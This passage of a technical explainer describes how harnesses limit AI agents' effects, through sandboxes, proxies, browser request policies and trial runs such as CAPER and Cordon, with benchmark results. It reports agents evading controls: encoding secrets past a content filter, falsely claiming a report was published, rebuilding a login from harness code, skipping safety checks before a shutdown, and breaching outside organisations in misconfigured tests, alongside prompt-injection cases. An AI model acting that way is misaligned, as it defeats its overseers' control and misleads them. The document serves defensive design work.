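An ordinary update can make a correct declaration false. In Metere's worked example, a skill fetches and summarises a web page. Its manifest declared fetching pages and reading from a cache, but the script also wrote to the cache. Metere considers catching this kind of mismatch the most common practical benefit of the analysis. The harness therefore repeats the analysis when it loads a skill, and if the result has changed, the skill loses its top grade.

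A simpler option is for the shop to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the code next to the declaration and treat the tool as unlabelled when the fingerprint changes. The fingerprint has to include the libraries the tool uses, since updating one can change what the tool does even if the tool's own files stay the same.

An update can also break the check. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a rule based on a wrong assumption about a tool's arguments may never match and produce no error. If the developer renames `amount` to `total`, a rule that denies calls with an `amount` above 500 would deny nothing. Uchibeke's engine requires the `amount` field, so it would refuse every call without it.

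The developer of a remote tool can change its code without changing its name, arguments or labels, and the shop has no copy of the code to fingerprint. The shop can compare the payment company's statement with its own ledger every day, but this reveals a double payment only after the money has gone. To prevent one, the shop needs a limit that the tool can't change. It could use a credential that the payment company caps at 500 dollars per order, if the company offers one.

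## What does a sandbox let a check rely on?

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach, and a check can rely on that limit for every program the agent might write. The check only has to confirm what the program can reach and that the policy permits even the worst use of it, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

As OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes, code that an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network its environment offers. The effect ceiling is the set of everything such code could do with them. If E(p, s) is the set of effects of program p in sandbox s, the ceiling is the union over all programs:

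K(s) = ⋃ₚ E(p, s)

In the earlier definition's terms, the check uses K(s) as its prediction B. Containment then holds for any code, and Turing's and Rice's theorems are no obstacle because the check doesn't have to analyse p. However, the prediction is less tight, so if the ceiling includes something forbidden, the check has to refuse every program, including `print(2 + 2)`.

### What the layers control

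The operating system determines which folders, called mounts, a sandboxed program can reach and whether it can write to them. A read-only mount blocks a write however the program spells the path. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this with an alias, a second path to a protected file. A check on the tool call let the write through and the file changed, but a sandbox blocked the same write.

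Write access to a folder can let a sandboxed program do more than it seems to, because other programs may run the files in that folder. If the sandboxed program edits a shell's startup file, the code it added runs outside the sandbox the next time someone opens a terminal. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore protects startup files and the agent's own settings, even in folders where the agent can otherwise write.

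A sandbox on Linux can start a program in a separate network namespace, which has no connection to the outside. If the program needs some network access, it has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards requests to approved domains and refuses the rest. Claude Code's proxy normally decides by the hostname the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program may be able to reach other hosts by giving the name of an approved one. It also warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let a program send data out.

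A sandbox can also block other ways out by limiting system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system's kernel to do things like open a file or start another program. A filter such as Linux's seccomp can block whole kinds of calls, which is simpler than evaluating each call as it happens. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. One such socket controls Docker, which manages containers, and according to Anthropic, access to it effectively gives a program access to the whole host.

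The remaining layer keeps credentials outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the owner can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real credential, so a program that leaks the placeholder reveals nothing useful. The proxy substitutes the real credential in requests to approved hosts, which requires it to decrypt that traffic.

A program can still misuse a credential it never holds. If `run_python` had a placeholder for the shop's payment credential and could reach the payment service, a program could refund 5,000 dollars. The 500-dollar rule therefore holds only if the program can't use the credential or the payment service itself limits what the credential can do.

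### The ceiling for `run_python`

Suppose the shop starts a new container for every call to `run_python`. The container has no network access, no credentials and no sockets to programs outside it. It has a read-only copy of the orders, without customers' names, and an empty folder for temporary files. The harness stops the program after 60 seconds, returns at most 10,000 characters of its output to the model and deletes the container.

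| Kind of effect | Most that any program can do |
|---|---|
| Refunds | None |
| Messages to anyone outside | None |
| Changes to the shop's records | None, since the program has only a copy |
| Reading | Every order in the copy |
| Writing | Temporary files, which the harness deletes |
| Output | 10,000 characters, which the model reads |

For any order k, the program adds nothing to the refund total, so the rule becomes

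already_refunded(k) + 0 ≤ 500

This holds for every order that was within the limit before the call, and running the program a thousand times doesn't change it. The call `import job; job.run()`, which told the earlier check nothing, can now go ahead without anyone reading `job.py`. The check reads the sandbox's configuration instead:

```
if sandbox.network != none: refuse
if sandbox.credentials != none: refuse
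if sandbox.sockets != none: refuse
if sandbox.mounts != approved_mounts: refuse
allow
```

The harness has to take these values from the container it is about to start. If they came from the tool call, the model could mark the network as off when it was on.

The program can still affect things outside the sandbox, but only through its output. It can print any order in the copy, and the model may then repeat the details to a customer. It could also print a wrong result, for example that a customer is owed 450 dollars instead of 45. If the agent then requests that amount through `refund`, the check will allow it. The ceiling covers only what the program does directly, so `refund` and `send_reply` still need their own checks.

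Small changes to the sandbox can raise the ceiling a lot. If a manager wants sales figures in euros, the shop might let the program contact a website with exchange rates. But a web request can send data as well as fetch it, so the ceiling would then include sending every order to that website. The shop could avoid this by having the harness download the rates and put them in the container as a file.

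### If a program can send one email, it can send the wrong one

Suppose the shop now wants programs to email the monthly sales report to the manager, so it opens a connection from the sandbox to the company's mail server. The ceiling then includes every email the server will accept. A program that emails the report to the manager has the same ceiling as one that emails the full list of orders to a competitor, so a check that relies on the ceiling has to allow both or refuse both.

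The shop can reduce the worst the program can do by having the mail server deliver these messages only to the manager. The program could still send the wrong figures or include data that the manager shouldn't have. A check needs the content of the message to detect either problem.

Singh and Srinivasa studied this problem with a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. In some runs, a file that the agent read contained a hidden instruction to send a secret to the same service. They compared a guard, which checks each tool call before it runs, with a sandbox. Each has information that the other lacks:

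| Action | Information available to the guard | Information available to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the call | The file that the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path in the call | Whether the mount allows writing |
| Send data to a service | The service's name and the content | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The mounts and network limits |

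Combining the two should therefore work better than using either alone, but the result depends on how they are connected. In the combined setup, the sandbox had no network access. If the guard approved an upload, the harness sent it from outside the sandbox. The guard had access to the upload's content, but its rule covered only the destination.

The table shows results from two sets of tasks, each run twice. An attack counts as harmful if a secret reached a server, a protected file changed or the agent contacted an unapproved server. The researchers judged harm from the files and from what the servers received, so they didn't count a "blocked" log entry as evidence.

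| Setup | Harmful attack runs, small set | Ordinary runs completed, small set | Harmful attack runs, large set | Ordinary runs completed, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with approved uploads sent from outside | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
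| The same, with a search for secrets in uploads | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all observed harm, but every ordinary task that needed an upload failed. When the harness sent approved uploads from outside the sandbox, those tasks worked again, but the leaks returned. In the large set, the guard alone had missed four leaks and two changes to protected files. Adding the sandbox stopped both file changes but none of the leaks, because the data left through the upload route that the harness had opened. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent to it.

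The search for secrets in the last row blocked any upload that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. In two runs, the agent got past it by sending the secret's value without the label in front of it. In a separate test, encoding the secret also worked. The search is a deny-list for content, and it has the same weakness as a deny-list for commands.

An allowlist for content did better. It accepted only one fixed status message, optionally followed by an encoded copy of a public text. The first version rejected both attacks but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a backslash and the letter n where the rule required a line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed that it had published the report. A second version accepted either form of line break and allowed both legitimate uploads while still stopping both attacks.

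These are small numbers from one model, on tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. Some of the attacks did no harm even without a defence, so a count of zero partly reflects attacks that never worked. The results still show how a leak can pass through two controls that both work as intended. For the shop, they suggest having the harness itself build the manager's email from a template and a few numbers, and relying on the ledger rather than the agent's word for whether a refund went through.

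### Browsers

A click contains even less information than a shell command. If the support agent issues refunds on the payment company's website, its tool call may be `click(412, 630)`. A click at that position might open an order on one page and confirm a refund on another. A network filter doesn't help much, because the agent needs the payment company's domain for both actions.

Blocking particular browser actions is also easy to get around. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was not allowed to open Hacker News directly. It searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

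Their system judges web requests instead of clicks. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send the website an HTTP request before anything changes there, and the request usually has a stable meaning. On GitLab, a site for managing code, a certain request always adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button triggered it. CELLMATE works in four steps:

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which gives each kind of request a name, such as `PlaceOrder`. It can also specify where to find important values, such as the total price.
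2. The developers or another trusted party write policies for these actions. A policy allows an action, denies it or sets a condition, such as a maximum price.
3. A language model selects the policies for the user's task and fills in the values. It works only from the user's request and the list of policies, so a malicious web page can't influence it. The user then confirms the choice.
4. An extension in the Chrome browser intercepts each request and applies the policies.

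For the support agent, a click on "Refund" would become a request that the check can treat like `refund("A-1043", 120)`. CELLMATE can also count requests, so a policy can limit how many purchases the agent makes as well as the price of each. Some values aren't in the request. On Amazon, for example, the extension has to read the total from the checkout page, which may not have updated yet.

The researchers tested enforcement with 12 scripts that attacked GitLab as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. The active policies allowed the agent only to read and write issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. Pages took 7.25% longer to load with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% longer with 300.

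All 12 attacks needed an action that the policy forbade, so the test confirms that the extension enforces its rules. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't judge the content of a permitted action. For example, an agent that is allowed to comment on an issue could post a secret in the comment.

Choosing the policy is also less certain than enforcing it. Three language models chose the right policies for at least 94% of tasks. On 32 shopping tasks with values to fill in, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. If the model enters 500 dollars instead of 50 and the user doesn't notice, the extension will enforce the 500-dollar limit.

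The sitemap also has to be complete, because any action it leaves out gets no more protection than it had before. The extension also doesn't check WebSockets, a separate channel that many sites use for live updates. Websites would have to adopt the system, although an administrator could write a sitemap for a few sites. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a malicious page can cause an action that the policy permits. The system tracks where information came from and who may receive it. Website owners label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted, and list who may read any private data in it. SPIDES replaces untrusted and private text with placeholders. The agent can ask to see the text behind a placeholder, but the system then treats everything the agent does afterwards as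 influenced by that text.

The rules depend on the kind of browser action:

| Browser action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read a page | Always allow |
| Click, open a page or submit a form on a site that the user trusts | Allow if no untrusted text has influenced the action |
| The same on other sites, or fill in a form on any site without submitting it | Allow if no untrusted text has influenced the action, or if the site may receive all the data involved |
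| Run code in the browser | Always block |

If an action fails one of the two middle rules, SPIDES asks the user. The second row is stricter than the third because the user may have an account on a trusted site, where a click could spend money or delete something.

SPIDES always blocks code because the code's effects can't be determined before it runs. Such code could fetch data from any site and click anything on any page. The browser's effect ceiling is far higher than the empty container's, because a program in the browser can act through every account where the user is logged in. It can do almost everything the user could do online.

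Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 artificial websites with five language models, 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To simulate the worst case, they replaced an agent's next actions with the attacker's whenever the agent read a malicious instruction. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that asks the user before data moves from one site to another.

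With SPIDES, the agents completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Agents using three of the five models completed more tasks with no defence or with SOPGuard. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The test assumed that the user always recognises an unsafe request.

The 0% follows from the design if the labels are correct, and the researchers labelled the test sites themselves. Real websites would have to add such labels and keep them up to date. SPIDES also has no rule about amounts, so if the support agent read a customer's message, which is untrusted text, SPIDES would ask for approval before a refund of any size. The shop would need a request check like CELLMATE's to enforce the 500-dollar limit.

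### What coding agents do by default

Coding agents need a shell for much of their work, so their makers must choose a default limit on what the shell can do. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use similar mechanisms but different default settings. The table is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, and Anthropic's documentation.

| | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Code |
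|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | Yes | No |
| Where can commands write? | The current workspace, including temporary folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
| Can commands use the network? | No, unless the user turns it on | Only through a proxy, with no domains approved at first |
| Mechanism on Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap, with seccomp optional |

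The last three entries for Claude Code apply once the user turns the sandbox on. Bubblewrap is a program that builds the restricted environment. On a Mac, both products use Apple's Seatbelt.

Because the sandbox restricts what they can do, both agents can run many commands without asking. Users therefore decide what to allow through the sandbox's settings instead of command by command, and some settings have larger effects than their names suggest. If a Codex user turns on the network without also turning on its filter, commands can reach the whole internet. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

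By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the entire computer, including files with credentials. Anthropic leaves it to the user to list which of these files to protect. Anthropic also stresses that file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a program can send out the secrets it reads, and without file limits, it may be able to gain network access by changing the system.

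The sandbox in Claude Code covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file tools follow separate permission rules, and local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers run with the user's full access. This separation is useful for a refund tool, which can hold the payment credential outside the sandbox. But if an MCP server offers a tool that runs commands, the agent gains a second shell with the user's full access. The owner can avoid this by running all of Claude Code inside a sandbox.

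When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code may also retry it outside, using a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. Depending on the mode, a person or a second model reviews the retry, or nobody does. The limit on what the command can affect therefore depends on where it runs, and a check has to read this parameter to determine which limit applies. The user can turn the retries off.

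The cloud version of Codex runs in two phases. During setup, the environment can use the network and the owner's secrets to install what the task needs. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the owner allows internet access.

### Microsoft's move of execution out of the trusted area

Microsoft changed the design of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems, after several failures that involved no attacker. At first, the harness, the agent's code and its credentials were on one machine. When the agent's GitHub access token expired during a test, it read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and got a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use. In another test, the agent had no tool for reading an image, so it sent the image to a free online text-recognition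 service.

A check inside the harness could have looked for such commands, but the agent could also read and change the check. Microsoft therefore left the model's reasoning and the harness in a trusted area and moved all code that the agent writes into a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It chose a microVM over a container because containers share the host's kernel. The agent can act freely inside the virtual machine, but the network outside blocks connections to any unapproved destination.

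Tools in the virtual machine receive a stand-in for each credential. The proxy accepts each stand-in only once, for one operation at one destination in one tool call, and then adds a short-lived real credential to the outgoing request. Such a stand-in is narrower than a placeholder that works for every request to an approved host. A stand-in limited to the operation "refund 120 dollars on order A-1043" would be narrow enough for the 500-dollar rule, but the operations in Microsoft's examples are broader, such as pushing to one branch of a code repository.

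The new design doesn't prevent every failure that led to it. Microsoft had told the agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, a logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because it remembered a similar case where doing so had been safe. The agent had valid access, and no sandbox could have distinguished this shutdown from a correct one. In production, Microsoft still requires a person's approval for every change and blocks deletions entirely.

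Microsoft's account contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how much safer the new design is. It does report that when one tool blocked an action, the agent could still perform it through another route that bypassed the check. Microsoft has since closed that gap.

### When the real ceiling is higher than the intended one

These guarantees apply only to the sandbox that is actually running, which may differ from the one its owners intended. This happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI concluded in its August technical report on the Hugging Face incident that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured.

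Ordinary settings can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it refuse to start instead. The harness should likewise refuse a `run_python` call if the container doesn't start as specified.

The owners can also test the sandbox's limits from inside. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a few commands that the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in the user's home folder. The agent has to run them, because commands that the user types usually run outside the sandbox. Each time the shop changes the container, it could run a short program inside it that tries to contact the payment service, edit the orders and read the payment credential. If any attempt succeeds, the 500-dollar rule no longer holds, though other routes may exist even if every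 attempt fails.

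## Can effects be inspected before they become permanent?

A harness can inspect a command's effects before keeping them if it runs the command on a system it can restore. This works well for changes to files. Nobody can reliably take back a message or a payment, so the harness has to hold those until the check finishes.

After a trial run, a check can use a record of the actual effects E, or at least those the harness can observe, instead of the prediction B. Without a trial run, a check based on a sandbox's effect ceiling has to assume that every program will do the worst the sandbox allows, and a check based on a command's text may miss what the command will do.

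*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the text of a command doesn't show what it will delete. A user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The effect of `clean` depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace, `clean` deletes only the `build` folder, and in another it deletes the source code and its history.

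### How CAPER runs a command before approving it

Wu and colleagues built CAPER, which handles each shell command in six steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command in the container with a time limit. A tracing program records the processes the command starts, the files they use and their attempts to connect to the network.
3. It holds back the command's output. Restoring the container later would not remove a password from the model's context.
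4. It writes an effects report of at most 8 kilobytes. The report lists lasting file changes, connection attempts and output, along with files that the same process had read earlier and might be passing on. It also lists any reads of credentials, and counts the events it leaves out.
5. An approver decides whether the effects fit the user's request. The approver is a language model separate from the agent, and it receives the request, the conversation, the command and the report.
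6. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the container as it now is and releases the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An allowed command runs only once, so the trial is also the real run. If CAPER repeated the command after approval, the second run's effects could differ from those the approver judged.

In one recorded case, the agent ran `check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project. The trial showed that the script read a credentials file and tried to connect to outside addresses, neither of which is needed to check dependencies. CAPER reduced the 165 KB trace to a 3.4 KB report, and the approver blocked the command.

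### The SABER benchmark

One of CAPER's two tests comes from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 716 tasks in simulated software projects. Each task has a reasonable request and a way to cause harm while fulfilling it. In 289 tasks, the project contains malicious instructions. In 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a note in the documentation, shows that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

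In one shortcut task, the agent must deal with old files from a single project. One tool moves only those files. A faster tool, which supposedly reclaims space, deletes a whole shared cache, including other projects' files.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without an approver. They left out runs where the model failed to make progress or refused unnecessarily. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in 54.7% of the remaining runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 84.7%. Across all models, the shortcut tasks led to harm almost as often as the tasks with malicious instructions (68.3% compared with 70.1%).

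SABER scores a run with fixed rules about commands and changes to the system, plus a language model that can add violations but not remove them. When Wu and colleagues checked these scores, they found errors much like those that text-based command filters make. For example, the rules had counted a search for the text "scp" as running `scp`, a program that copies files to other computers. Wu and colleagues corrected the rules and applied the new version to every system they compared.

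### Results and costs

Wu and colleagues used SABER's 682 shell-only tasks and their own benchmark, YoloFS-Ext. YoloFS-Ext has 102 dangerous tasks, in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. Each dangerous task has a harmless version that differs only in the tool's code, so blocking the tool in the harmless version is always a mistake.

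The table compares CAPER with three of the six systems tested. CARE applies rules to the command's text and passes unclear cases to a language model. Auto Mode, Claude Code's own approver, bases its decisions on the conversation and the agent's tool calls. YoloFS shows the agent its file changes after each command and lets it undo them.

| System | Harmful, SABER | Completed safely, SABER | Harmful, YoloFS-Ext | Completed safely, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
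|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| Auto Mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The systems in the table don't all use the same harness, so the fairest comparison is a separate one inside Claude Code. With Auto Mode, 14.8% of the SABER tasks and 62.7% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm. When CAPER replaced it, those shares fell to 10.0% and 6.9%.

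The 1.0% false refusal rate represents one harmless twin out of 102. It is weak evidence about SABER, where CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. SABER has no harmless twins, so it's unclear how many of these blocks were necessary. The share of tasks completed safely fell by about 9 percentage points compared with no approval, while the share where the agent stopped or asked the user before doing any harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%.

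The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without the effects report. The snapshot and tracing added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. Most of the delay therefore comes from the language model, and using a fixed rule instead could avoid that part.

Wu and colleagues also varied the approver's information. When the approver saw the conversation and the command but no report, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When a language model predicted the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With observed effects, it blocked 7.8% of the twins, and harm fell to 1.0%. Observing effects instead of predicting them therefore reduced false refusals more than it reduced harm.

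The YoloFS results suggest that the agent shouldn't judge its own changes. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Each system attempted each task only once, and no attacker adapted to CAPER. An attacker could persuade the approver with text placed in a file or output, much as the fake administrator's note misled Ray's judges.

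### Can a fixed rule make the decision?

CAPER's approver is a language model, so CAPER is not a deterministic check, but a fixed rule could use the same record of effects. One result suggests this might work well. When the approver received only the command and the effects report, without the request or the conversation, 1.0% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked no twins. However, the harm in this benchmark never affects a file named in the request. In real work, a user may ask for a deletion that would be harmful in another task, and a rule can allow it only if someone has specified when it is acceptable.

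*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues at Brown University and three other institutions, describes a tool that could supply such a rule with evidence. The tool, ef, is a Linux command that a user puts in front of another command to capture its effects on files. That command appears to work on the real files, but ef puts an empty layer on top of them. When the command changes a file, the new version goes into this layer, and when it deletes one, ef leaves a marker there. The real files stay the same.

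Afterwards, the layer contains all the program's file changes. The user or another program can apply them, discard them or apply only those in certain folders. They can also save the layer and run the next command on top of it, as if the changes had already been applied.

Commands took between 1.0 and 8.3 times as long with ef as without it. Small commands such as `cp`, which copies files, slowed the most, because even a command that does almost nothing takes about 0.17 seconds with ef. Lamprou and colleagues designed ef to protect against accidents, not against malicious programs that try to get around it. The user also has to turn off network access with a separate option, because discarding file changes doesn't undo a message that has already been sent.

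### A clean-up script that deletes too much

Suppose the shop's support agent also looks after a folder called `/photos`. It contains customers' photographs of damaged goods in `originals` and smaller copies in `resized`. From this folder, the agent runs `clean-copies 2026-08` to delete the copies from August. The script has two lines:

```
cd "/photos/resized/$1"
rm -rf *
```

The first line changes to the month's folder, with `2026-08` in place of `$1`. The second deletes everything in the current folder. If someone has removed the month's folder, the first line fails, but the shell still runs the second, which deletes everything in `/photos`. Lamprou and colleagues give a similar example, in which a command suggested by a language model can delete all of a user's files when its `cd` fails.

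A check on the command's text has no way to distinguish the two cases, and even reading the script isn't enough without knowing whether the folder exists. A trial run shows the difference:

| Effect | August folder exists | August folder is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Files deleted in `resized/2026-08` | 310 | 0 |
| Files deleted elsewhere in `resized` | 0 | 2,900 |
| Files deleted in `originals` | 0 | 1,450 |
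| Attempts to use the network | 0 | 0 |

The shop can now use a fixed rule:

```
if the script did not finish: discard
if it tried to use the network: discard
if it created or changed any file: discard
if it deleted anything outside /photos/resized/2026-08: discard
apply the changes
```

The rule applies the changes in the first case and discards them in the second. It takes the month from the command's argument, so the shop should accept only a year and a month as that argument. Otherwise, the argument `../originals` would make the rule allow changes to the customers' photographs.

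The rule should use the complete list of changes. CAPER's report summarises long lists for the language model, and a summary could leave out a path the rule needs.

A fixed rule can also use the shop's records. If the agent has to delete the photographs for closed claims, the rule can check that every deleted photograph belongs to a closed claim. A limit on the number of deletions is simpler, but it would block a large legitimate clean-up and allow the loss of a single important photograph.

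It is usually safer to apply all of a command's changes or none, because applying only the permitted ones can itself cause harm. Suppose a script archives photographs by copying them to one folder and deleting the originals from another. If the rule permits the deletions but not the new files, the photographs are lost.

### Cordon's transactions for whole tasks

CAPER asks for a decision after each command, but some harm appears only when several steps are considered together. Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues, therefore waits until the end of the task. It borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. A task goes through three phases:

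- Prepare: the agent's file changes go into a separate copy, which its later steps use. Outgoing messages and requests go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results influenced each later step.
- Validate: Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox, the agent's permissions and the links between steps against its policy. It can ask a person to approve a particular action.
- Commit or abort: Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the messages, or discards both.

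In their main example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon links the message to the summary and the summary to the logs, so it can stop the message if Slack isn't an approved destination for secrets.

This still works if the agent has rephrased or encoded the key, which can defeat a search for the key itself. But the record shows only that the logs influenced the message, not that the key is in it, so a strict rule would also block a harmless summary of the logs.

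For the refund agent, two refunds of 300 dollars on one order would both wait in the outbox, where the check would add them up and could block both. A check on each call, even with a running total, would allow the first refund to be paid before the second reached the check. However, the agent doesn't receive the payment service's reply until after the release, so it can't continue if its next step depends on that reply.

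Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, all 45 led to a forbidden effect. They also built simplified versions of nine existing kinds of defence and tried each on five of the workflows. These defences stopped 14 forbidden effects in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed both the workflows and the simplified defences, so the gap may be smaller against real products.

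One of the workflows was a clean-up command that deleted many files inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox permitted this, but Cordon stopped it because the number of files exceeded a fixed limit.

All 45 workflows were risky, so they can't be used to measure the rate of false refusals. On parts of two benchmarks with ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on one, and 100% both ways on the other). The risky workflows took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected risky actions, because tasks ended early, and 31.4 seconds when the reviewer approved them.

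Undoing the file changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent's work could continue after all 15 trials of scripted failures. The ordinary commands for restoring files in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not continue in any of the trials. With an added command that removes untracked files, it could continue in 12 of the 15.

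### Messages and payments

Restoring the container does not return money that a payment service has already sent. CAPER therefore disables the network and reports what the command tried to contact. Wu and colleagues suggest that other systems could send requests to a proxy that records them and returns a placeholder reply.

The placeholder reply can cause problems. Suppose `run_python` requests a refund, receives the placeholder "accepted" and then marks the customer's claim as settled. If the real service later refuses the payment, the shop's records are wrong. Holding a request back works best when nothing else in the program depends on the reply.

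Wu and colleagues would allow connections to approved sites, such as those that supply software packages, because a rollback also removes whatever the program downloaded. But a request can also send data out, and a rollback doesn't bring that data back.

The outbox has a similar limit, because Cordon can make a set of file changes permanent together but has to send messages and payments one at a time. If the connection fails after the first of three refunds, one customer has the money and two are still waiting. Cordon records what it has sent and uses idempotency keys to avoid paying twice, but it can't take back the first refund.

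### Programs that behave differently in a trial

Some programs check the date, make random choices or detect a sandbox, so a malicious program could behave well during the trial and cause harm later. Because CAPER keeps the result of the run it observed, later behaviour can't change the effects that the approver has judged. But one of those effects may be a file that runs later, such as a startup script. A fixed rule should block changes to such files unless the task needs them.

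Isolation can also change the behaviour of an honest program. Without a network, a program may stop halfway, so its record covers only what it did before stopping. Programs inside ef appear to run as the system's administrator, so they can write to files that are normally write-protected, and a trial might succeed where the real command would have failed.

An attacker can also split a harmful change into several commands that look harmless individually. CAPER's approver has the earlier conversation but judges one command at a time. A check at the end of the task is more likely to catch the combined result, though neither CAPER nor Cordon has been tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

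### When the real system changes in the meantime

Suppose `clean-copies` runs on a layer above the real files, and a colleague edits one of the August copies before the shop applies the layer's changes. Applying them would delete the colleague's new version. Lamprou and colleagues don't describe any step in ef that detects this. CAPER avoids the problem while the agent works directly in its container, but the problem returns if someone later copies the results into a shared project.

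A standard remedy is to record the version of every file the program read or changed. Let R be the files it read and W the files it changed or deleted. The harness applies the changes only if

version_now(x) = version_at_trial(x) for every x in R ∪ W

If any version differs, the harness discards the result and repeats the trial. It must also lock these files while it compares the versions and applies the changes, or someone could edit one in between. Cordon locks the files it is about to change, and after a crash it checks whether they still match its plan. Chen and colleagues did not test what happens when a person edits the same files during a task.

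When refunds wait in an outbox, the harness also has to apply the 500-dollar rule as it releases each payment, checking and updating the running total at that moment. An earlier approval isn't enough, because another support session may have refunded money on the same order since then.

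## How can checks follow the calls that a program makes while it runs?

A harness can apply its check again to each call that a running program makes. With this recursive mediation, the shop could let programs in `run_python` issue refunds and still enforce the 500-dollar rule, provided the programs cannot bypass the check. The harness can treat calls in the same way when they come from child processes that a program starts or from sub-agents, which are agents that take over part of a task. The rules that a check can enforce depend on where it intercepts the call, because a check on a function call receives an order number and an amount, while a check in the operating system may receive only a network address.

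### Stub functions

A program calls a stub function like any other function, but the stub only forwards its name and arguments to the harness and waits for an answer. Suppose the shop adds a `refund` stub to the container for `run_python`. The container still has no network access or payment credential, only a single channel to the harness. When a program calls the stub, the harness runs the same check as for a direct call to `refund`. If the check allows the refund, the harness makes the payment and sends the result back to the container.

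Now suppose a customer has confirmed four claims on three orders, and the model writes a loop to pay them:

```
for claim in read_claims("claims.csv"):
    refund(claim.order_id, claim.amount)
```

The program's text contains no amounts, but the harness receives them one by one as the loop runs:

| Call from the program | Total on the order so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `refund("B-2210", 80)` | 0 | Allow |
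| `refund("A-1043", 300)` | 0 | Allow |
| `refund("A-1043", 300)` | 300 | Refuse, since the total would be 600 |
| `refund("C-3307", 150)` | 0 | Allow, if the program gets this far |

If the stub raises an error when the harness refuses, and the program doesn't handle it, the program stops and the claim on C-3307 remains unpaid. If the stub returns "refused" as an ordinary value and the program ignores it, the loop continues. No order exceeds the limit in either case. But the program might report that it paid all four claims, so the harness should give the model its own record of the payments.

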